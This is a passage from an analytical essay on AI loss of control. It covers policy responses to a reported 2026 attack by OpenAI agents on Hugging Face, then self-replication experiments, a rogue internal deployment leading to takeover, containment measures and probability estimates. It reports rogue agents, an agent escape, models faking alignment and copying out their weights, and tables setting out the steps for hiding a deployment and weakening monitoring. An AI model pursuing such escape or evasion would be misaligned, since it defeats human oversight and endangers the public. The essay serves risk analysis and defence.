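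The larger gap comes after the research stage. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and from then on it relies less on isolation and more on monitoring, automatic safeguards and the model's own alignment. Yet it admits that during research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. A patient misaligned model would try to behave well until it passed the review. The review might catch such a model, since it includes tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor. But a model has more reason to recognise these tests than any others.

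OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this standard an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet the company's practice.

### A request for brakes

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's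 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down and didn't define the point at which one should. That helped people with very different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted their disagreement. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and hoped for many superintelligences living alongside people.

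thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the statement, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The count included every kind of employee, and senior researchers were much more likely to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

Nate Soares thought the statement was still "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would be satisfied with being told that better commutes weren't guaranteed. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought the vagueness was worth accepting, given how many people signed and how senior they were. Both seem right. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but it gives little reason to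 think they would accept any particular limit.

It is also unclear how much the attack influenced the statement, which doesn't mention it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4, before the agents reached Hugging Face, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The attack probably increased support for an idea that was already spreading.

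On September 4, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter that urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released Astra three days before he wrote this. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, then told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

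### How would a limit work?

In November, Pachocki proposed a shared measure for such limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the measure as perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI measures perplexity before the later stages of training, on internal code that it has kept out of the training data.

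Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small drop separates an early chatbot from a system that does research mathematics, so a limit would need very exact measurement. Under Pachocki's plan, companies wouldn't cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

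In an essay on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked all frontier companies to accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They named no outside body to check that companies kept to the limits.

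Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company isn't comparable to 0.8 at another. A cap would also cover only the first stage of training, and companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. A perplexity limit would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equal because both had a loss of about 0.904, even though Anthropic's capability index rated them 127 and 142.5.

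This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but not to having limits. Perplexity may have an advantage over ordinary tests, because a model that hasn't been through the later stages of training is presumably less likely to underperform on purpose. Companies could combine a limit on perplexity with one on later training, and have outsiders measure both on the same hidden text. Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would address the biggest weakness of OpenAI's version, that each company would check its own compliance.

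### Bills, hearings and lawsuits

Congress reacted quickly at first. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down a model, to report incidents and to preserve evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to shut down any system the Secretary judged capable of "catastrophic harm" (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill, and pushed for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

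Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published on November 23, discusses three proposals in California and Congress, none of which was law. For a legislature, authorising an emergency shutdown is easier than establishing what evidence should trigger one, who may order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September suggests that testing deserves more attention than it usually gets.

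On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, pointed out that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is a problem when an agent chose the target. He suggested strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." The Democrat Andy Kim worried that nobody knew how many incidents had gone unreported.

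Others used existing law to respond. On September 29, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke California's computer-access law. The group is asking for a court order against unauthorised access to other people's systems and is not seeking money. OpenAI called the case completely without merit. California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials had said the attack fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. Two days after suing, the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and oversight, but these aren't yet law.

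Three days after the suit, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the Republicans' participation as notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. The founders cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. The polling shows that the public cares about AI, but without comparable figures from before July, it is unclear whether the attack contributed to that concern, since people also worry about AI for other reasons, such as jobs.

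The Trump administration had already restricted frontier models before OpenAI's announcement. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The United States can therefore act quickly on evidence of dangerous capabilities, without a new law or a disaster. But delaying a release does little about loss of control if the danger comes from a model still in testing.

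International steps have been modest. At the United Nations on September 22, Britain's prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. But AISI, the institute responsible for much of that work, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI informed European Union authorities about the attack, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. The United States and China had no binding agreement on the pace of AI development by early December.

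### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by racing, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

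Inspections could change this. If an inspector catches a racing company with probability q and fines it F, racing yields 4 − qF against a slow rival and 1 − qF against a racing one. Slowing down is better in both cases once qF is greater than 1. With a fine of 5, inspectors would have to catch only slightly more than 20% of cheats. Inspections can therefore be imperfect, but they have to exist before the slowdown, which is a good reason to develop the tools first, as "Pacing the Frontier" proposed.

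OpenAI paused alone, and Altman and Brockman say the September halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But a company that has just broken into someone else's computers has its own reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits, so OpenAI's pauses don't show that it would slow down mainly for the public's benefit.

The same reasoning applies to countries. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States couldn't afford a pause because China wouldn't join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, made the same argument at the hearing, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared falling behind if China set no similar limits. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. That is a good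 reason to think China would want to keep AI under control, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow development, because a government can fear both rogue AI and a rival's lead.

Companies that try to coordinate also risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. The suit may well fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the talks that companies would need to agree on a shared limit.

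Money and politics make new rules even harder to pass. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt a lot of voters. Companies may also lobby against rules that resemble the ones they ask for. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require, but voluntary safeguards don't bind its rivals, and the company can drop them later. Microsoft goes further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which cites recent loss-of-control incidents and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

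### How good a warning was the attack?

The eight conditions in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* can help explain this uneven response. The essay doesn't grade the Hugging Face attack against them, so the grades below are new, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
| Timely | Probably met | People regained control, though nobody knows how much time is left |
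| Visceral | Doubtful | It alarmed people in the industry, including Altman, but hurt nobody and left no striking images |
| Sudden | Met | The attack took days, and the public learned of OpenAI's role in a single announcement |
| Unexpected | Partly met | The scale of the agents' cooperation was new, but the public already expects cyberattacks |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible |
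| Producing backlash | Partly met | It led to lawsuits and calls to slow down, but fear of China pushed the other way |
| Met by an available response | Partly met | Companies knew how to improve isolation and monitoring, but nobody had a working system for slowing AI across companies and countries |

The attack did best on attribution, which is probably where an AI-assisted pandemic would do worst. The last row of the table fits what happened afterwards. OpenAI strengthened a sandbox because it had engineers who could do that within weeks. The tools for a verified international slowdown didn't exist, and so far people have mostly called for someone to build them.

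### Was the warning heeded?

Unlike people in the near-miss experiments, who tended to treat a lucky escape as a success, OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. It twice stopped important work, committed substantial resources to monitoring, and replaced a rule that had let staff ignore an alarm. When another agent escaped in September, the company caught it in minutes and found weaknesses in the shutdown system before a more dangerous model could exploit them. Executives at competing companies now openly support preparing for a slowdown, and politicians from both American parties have taken up the issue. After "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo became more hopeful that people would choose a safer path, though he described his probabilities as guesses.

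Nearly everything that has changed in practice depends on one company's willingness to keep paying for it. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the July attack. Its new barriers would make a repeat much less likely, but they protect less against a model that behaves well until employees give it wider access. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. His colleague Jacob Coxon left, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

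OpenAI seems to have heeded the attack as a warning about poor security, but companies and governments do not yet seem to have heeded it as a warning about permanent loss of control. It is a bit early to call this a failure, because the American nuclear industry took almost nine months to set up its new safety body after Three Mile Island, and early December is only four and a half months after OpenAI announced its part in the attack. But if people had 16 months from that announcement, as in the earlier example, more than a quarter of the time has passed.

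## What would make an escape permanent?

An AI agent can get out of its test environment without permanently escaping human control. AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that, as far as anyone knows, never left OpenAI's computers. An agent like this can send commands to outside machines, but the model choosing them stays where its developer can switch it off. After that, programs the agent left elsewhere may keep running, but they can't make new plans.

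### What an escaped system would need

To stay free, an AI would need copies of itself on computers that its developer doesn't control, or at least doesn't check. Each copy would include the model's weights and the software that turns the model into an agent. The copies would need computing power, which the AI could steal, rent, or get from people who cooperated, knowingly or not. They would have to survive attempts to remove them, and eventually the AI would have to keep its hardware running without human help.

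In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers most of this list: getting resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and staying on them for a long time. The five frontier models they tested succeeded at many of the components but didn't pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

Independence from human upkeep is much further off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. It might survive locally with only some of these. If a tenth of an AI's computers broke down each year and nobody replaced them, it would lose half of them in under seven years. But it could put this problem off for a long time, because people would keep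 making chips and repairing power stations for their own purposes.

### Copies on other people's computers

An AI taking the external route spreads across computers that belong to other people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. Until this year, researchers had mostly tested the steps of self-replication separately, or had given the agent access to the new machine in advance.

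In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence for Palisade Research. They told an agent to break into a second server, find login details there, and install a working model with its software and instructions. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Attempts, leaving out refusals | Share that produced a working copy |
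|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |

The Qwen models, whose weights are downloadable, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Their scores therefore measure how well they can break in and set up a model, not whether they could escape from Anthropic or OpenAI. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of its 82 attempts, partly because it refused in 46 of them, though a model that wanted to escape presumably wouldn't refuse.

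Copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, with no human help after the first instruction. In separate laboratory tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third.

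At a 6% success rate, an agent needs about 17 attempts per copy. That is no great obstacle if failed attempts have no consequences, but in a defended network any failure could set off an alarm. Air and colleagues' servers had no such defences. Each had one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, login details that a real server would rarely expose, and a processor powerful enough to run the model. The agents also knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the real internet would probably be the main bottleneck.

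*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a larger network. A worm is a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next, and this one used a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks relied on.

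Guan and colleagues put known vulnerabilities on every machine and built software that gave the model the hacking knowledge it lacked. Their result is therefore better evidence of what a criminal could build than of what a model could do on its own initiative. However, they didn't try to hide the worm, so a real one might be harder to find.

The newest evidence concerns much smaller computers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 12, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, which according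 to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious. They reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. The 2026 experiments provide considerably stronger evidence, but one of the review's main criticisms still applies to them. Like the 19 studies, they don't give strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues add that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since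 nobody can responsibly release a self-copying AI to see how far it gets. The evidence may therefore look incomplete until the first real case.

All of these experiments measured what models can do when people tell them to replicate. Air and colleagues cite work by AISI that found no spontaneous attempts, even as models' scores on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Current models seem to need fairly specific instructions or training before they try to copy themselves, though people could provide these by accident.

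### Could defenders remove every copy?

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in number over a period of days. Suppose it takes four days when nobody interferes. Its numbers grow as long as the average copy survives for more than

4 / ln 2 ≈ 5.8 days.

Air and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, which would be too slow. The owner of a television box might never check for one.

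Once there are many copies, even a nearly perfect search will probably miss some. If a search has an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, it has a 90% chance of removing all of 10 copies but only a 0.004% chance of removing all of 1,000. About 10 of the 1,000 would survive, and they would multiply back to 1,000 in 27 days. Three weekly searches would have about a 99% chance of removing every copy if the survivors were no harder to find than the rest. But if 10 copies survived because they were on computers that nobody could search, further searches would miss them too.

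A small replicator might therefore be impossible to eradicate and still not threaten human control of anything else. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advises making systems harder to infect but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". Humans would then have permanently lost control of one AI, though the harm might be modest. The loss would become much more serious if the copies could improve themselves, or if an escaped frontier model used them to hide.

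The external route would be harder for a frontier model. It would have to get its weights past the company's security, or recreate them, and it might need specialised hardware to run. Air and colleagues expect these barriers to fall as small models improve and large ones become cheaper to run.

### A rogue deployment that the company keeps running

An AI that stayed inside the company that built it would avoid most of these problems. Its weights would already be there, and the company would pay for the electricity and replace broken chips. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, Cotra described how a takeover could start this way.

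| Step | What the AI gains | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hide a rogue deployment inside an AI company | Continued use of the company's computers | Staff notice work that nobody authorised |
| They weaken the company's security and monitoring | Time, and less risk of discovery | Monitoring that the agents can't reach, or outside inspectors |
| They recruit later, more capable models and try to shape those models' aims | Abilities that the first agents lacked | The later models have other aims, or report the plot |
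| The company hands more of its operations and research to these models | Control over how future AI develops | People keep the most important decisions |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on the models | A chance to seize power by force | Governments keep alternatives that the company doesn't supply |

Based on the right-hand column, which is an addition to Cotra's argument, the early steps seem the easiest to interrupt, since any alert staff member might find the deployment. Interrupting the last step would require a government to change how it works. But the early steps are also the hardest to notice. If a company ran a million agents at once, a group the size of the one on the July message board would be only 0.12% of them.

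The third step seems the most doubtful. A later model might have different aims, for the same reasons that CoCo-Q's reliance on its successor was questionable. Shaping a model's aims is also harder than hiding from staff, and developers don't yet know how to shape them reliably even with full access and no need for secrecy. But the rogue agents might not need to shape those aims precisely. If later models merely failed to report them, the rogue deployment could survive for another generation of models.

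On this route, everything stays in buildings where people can cut the power, but a quick off switch such as OpenAI's halt system helps only if somebody decides to use it. On the external route, people may know exactly what is happening but be unable to reach every copy. An AI could also combine the two by keeping a few copies outside the company in case staff discovered the deployment inside it.

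### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher bases an emergency plan on the distinction between losses of control that are extremely costly to reverse and those that are impossible to reverse. In the first case, people need to contain the AI, remove it, and rebuild. In the second, no emergency plan will help, so the only useful work is to make such a loss less likely beforehand.

For an AI that actively resists people, Gruetzemacher sorts the recoverable cases by how capable it is and how deeply it has established itself.

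| | Not yet established | Deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | A swarm of simple copies on many devices |
| **Highly capable** | A newly escaped AI that still depends on identifiable computers | A powerful AI embedded in infrastructure and prepared for countermeasures |

The newly escaped AI is the most urgent case, because people have a short time to act before it sets up copies elsewhere. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The paper also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so people could spend much of that time before the AI spreads deciding whether the incident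 is an emergency.

Gruetzemacher groups containment measures into three classes. The mildest, such as isolating one system, stay within a single data centre. The next class includes shutting down groups of data centres, disconnecting networks and disabling robots. The most severe class involves shutting off power and production over wide areas, which would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people and so makes sense only if the alternative is probably worse.

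Hidden copies of a contained AI might lie dormant and start again when people reconnected the networks, so people would have to find the copies first or leave the restrictions in place. They would be strongly tempted to reconnect, especially if the AI seemed inactive. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had approached an existential scale.

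Whether an escape is permanent depends partly on how people have prepared, so nobody can classify it by looking at the AI alone. If power stations have shutdown controls that only a person on site can operate, an AI that takes over the grid's software creates a problem that is expensive but solvable. Gruetzemacher also recommends stockpiling food and medicine, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that people can survive. This seems right, and the stockpiles would be useful in other disasters too.

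### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines what a government could do about a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. It considers specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth. In principle, one country could use any of these quickly without waiting for others to agree.

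The AI tools would probably do the least damage. One version would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. Another, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the resources that the rogue AI needed. Gruetzemacher notes that a hunter would probably have to be as free of restrictions as its target, so using one might create a second control problem. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete with the rogue AI. Both ideas are hypothetical, and a government that began developing them only in an emergency would probably be too late.

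A government could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the protocols that connect its networks. The internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete shutdown may be practically impossible, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*. A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's spread and make its copies harder to coordinate. But it would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to organise the response, and copies already on local computers would keep running.

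An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics directly. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. But a pulse reaches no further than the horizon. From a height h above a planet of radius R, the share of the surface within the horizon is

h / (2(R + h)).

With h = 250 miles and R = 3,959 miles, this is about 3%. Covering the whole planet from that height would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice because the circles would overlap. The pulse would weaken towards the edge of each circle, and shielded computers might survive even where ordinary power grids failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

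Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarises Vermeer as concluding that none of the three is a reliable solution and that all risk catastrophic collateral damage. They might still be better than nothing against an AI that was about to kill everyone. Their main value now may be to show that recovery is far less destructive before an AI has spread.

Any of these options would also require leaders to know what they were fighting. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who or what was behind the attack was a key need. A government that blamed a rival country might retaliate against it while the AI kept spreading.

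### When people can't afford to switch it off

People can lose control of an AI even though the off switch still works. Suppose leaders think there is a probability p that an AI is hostile and will cause a loss L if they leave it running. Shutting it down costs C and certainly works. On expected losses alone, they should shut it down if

p > C / L.

Take L as the $550 trillion from Stix and colleagues' severity scale.

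| Cost of shutting down | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | 1.8% |
| $100 trillion | 18% |
| $300 trillion | 55% |

The costs are illustrative, but C would rise as AI took over more of the economy. Today, shutting down the largest models would annoy a lot of people and hurt some companies. If AI ran the hospitals, farms and power grid, and few people remembered how to do the work, a shutdown might kill millions. If leaders also thought a shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, every probability in the table would double. The last one would exceed 100%, so no amount of evidence could justify a shutdown.

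Meanwhile, a patient AI would try to keep p low by behaving well. The point of no return would come when the required probability rose above what the available evidence could support. The AI might do nothing unusual that day, the economy would probably be growing, and engineers could truthfully tell a minister that they could turn the system off.

Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a passive loss of control in which, over years, people lose their skills and let oversight decay. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could obtain enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. They think economic and strategic pressure will probably bring society to this state. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't completely remove the danger.

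People can depend on a technology without losing control of it. They couldn't switch off electricity everywhere without a catastrophe, but they can still repair or replace any part of the grid. Control over an AI depends on how hard it would be to do without that particular AI. If a hospital could switch overnight to an unrelated model, C would stay low however much medicine relied on AI in general. If every available model were a near-copy of the suspect one, as Hubinger expects, changing supplier wouldn't help much. Keeping older software and trained staff in reserve would also lower C, but companies have little reason to pay for staff they may never need.

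### Which defences will last?

The case for recovery is fairly strong at present. The most capable models need scarce hardware in large data centres, which their owners can switch off. Defenders also have AI, and physical industry can't run without people.

| Obstacle for an escaped AI | Likely change over time |
|---|---|
| Capable models need scarce hardware | Weakens as small models improve |
| People can switch off data centres | Remains possible but becomes more expensive |
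| Defenders and rival AIs resist it | Could strengthen or weaken |
| Industry needs human workers | Weakens as robots improve, probably more slowly |

Hardware may be the first of these obstacles to weaken. In Air and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single data-centre chip, and they judge it small enough for the best consumer hardware. But an escaped model's success in a conflict would depend on its ability relative to that of its defenders, and the strongest models will presumably still need large data centres. A model that could hide on home computers would therefore face defenders with much better AI.

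Better AI could help defenders. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers reach them. They also recommend dividing networks into sections that don't automatically trust each other, which would slow any worm, whether or not it used AI. But AI defenders are only useful if they are on people's side. If most were near-copies of the escaped model, they might ignore or help it.

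Some proposed defences wouldn't depend on being cleverer than the AI. Gruetzemacher describes a RAND proposal to base security on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence couldn't get around. The AI would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people. If it needed to persuade five people and each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, it would avoid discovery only about a third of the time. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an EA Forum post, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one that was obeying a terrorist or a hostile government. That would be a great advantage over confining one particular AI, but somebody would have to secure a vast amount of old infrastructure in advance.

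The need for human workers will probably last longest, because building robots and factories takes time even when the designs are ready. Until robots can maintain the whole supply chain, an AI that killed everyone would eventually lose its own hardware. This gives a far-sighted AI a reason to keep people alive and the economy working, but it doesn't automatically give people control. Workers could use the AI's dependence on them against it only if they knew what they were maintaining and enough of them were willing to stop working.

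## How likely is the whole path, and what would lower the odds?

People have never permanently lost control of an AI, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. But people can split the path into steps, estimate how likely each one is, and see which measures would make the whole path less likely.

### The path in three steps

A misaligned AI has to become able to escape and disposed to try, people have to fail to heed any warning, and the escape has to be irreversible. Let a be the chance of such an AI, w the chance of a heeded warning given that AI, and r the chance that people can't reverse the escape if they have heeded no warning. The chance of the whole path is

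a × (1 − w) × r.

People heed a warning only if a warning event occurs (with probability v), people recognise it (n), and someone acts on it effectively and in time (h). The probability of all three is w = v × n × h. With v = 0.8, n = 0.7 and h = 0.3, w is about 17%. Doubling h to 0.6 raises w to about 34%. All the numbers in this breakdown are illustrative.

Improving the weakest factor, the chance that people act in time, could raise w the most. Making action in time certain would raise w from 17% to 56%, while making a warning event certain would raise it only to 21%, and making recognition certain would raise it to 24%. In the original example, warnings fail 83% of the time. In 20% of all cases no warning event happens, in 24% people don't recognise it, and in 39% they recognise it but don't act in time. So only about a quarter of the failures involve no warning event.

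If a is 0.2 and r is 0.3, the whole path has a probability of about 5%. Doubling h lowers this to 4%, while halving r lowers it to 2.5%.

But the steps aren't independent. Rapid progress would sooner produce an AI able to escape, and would leave less time to act on a warning and to build defences. A patient AI would hide until it had a good chance of escaping permanently, so v would be low when r was high. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely.

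| World | a | 1 − w | r | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, impatient AI | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Rapid progress, patient AI | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 8.5% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 5%, but the real answer is 8.5%, because the bad conditions occur together. Some other connections lower the probability. If misalignment were common, a would be higher, but so would v, because people would probably see more botched attempts, as titotal argued.

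### What the published estimates measure

Paul Christiano's published view is the closest to this path, though he expected AIs to commit lesser crimes long before a takeover. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). This is the outcome in question, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is also worried but no more precise. Axios quotes him as saying a genuine loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act", perhaps through agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

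An estimate of the probability of permanent loss of control wouldn't need to be lowered further for the chance that people heed a warning. People lose control permanently only if no warning leads to effective action in time, so the estimate already accounts for that chance.

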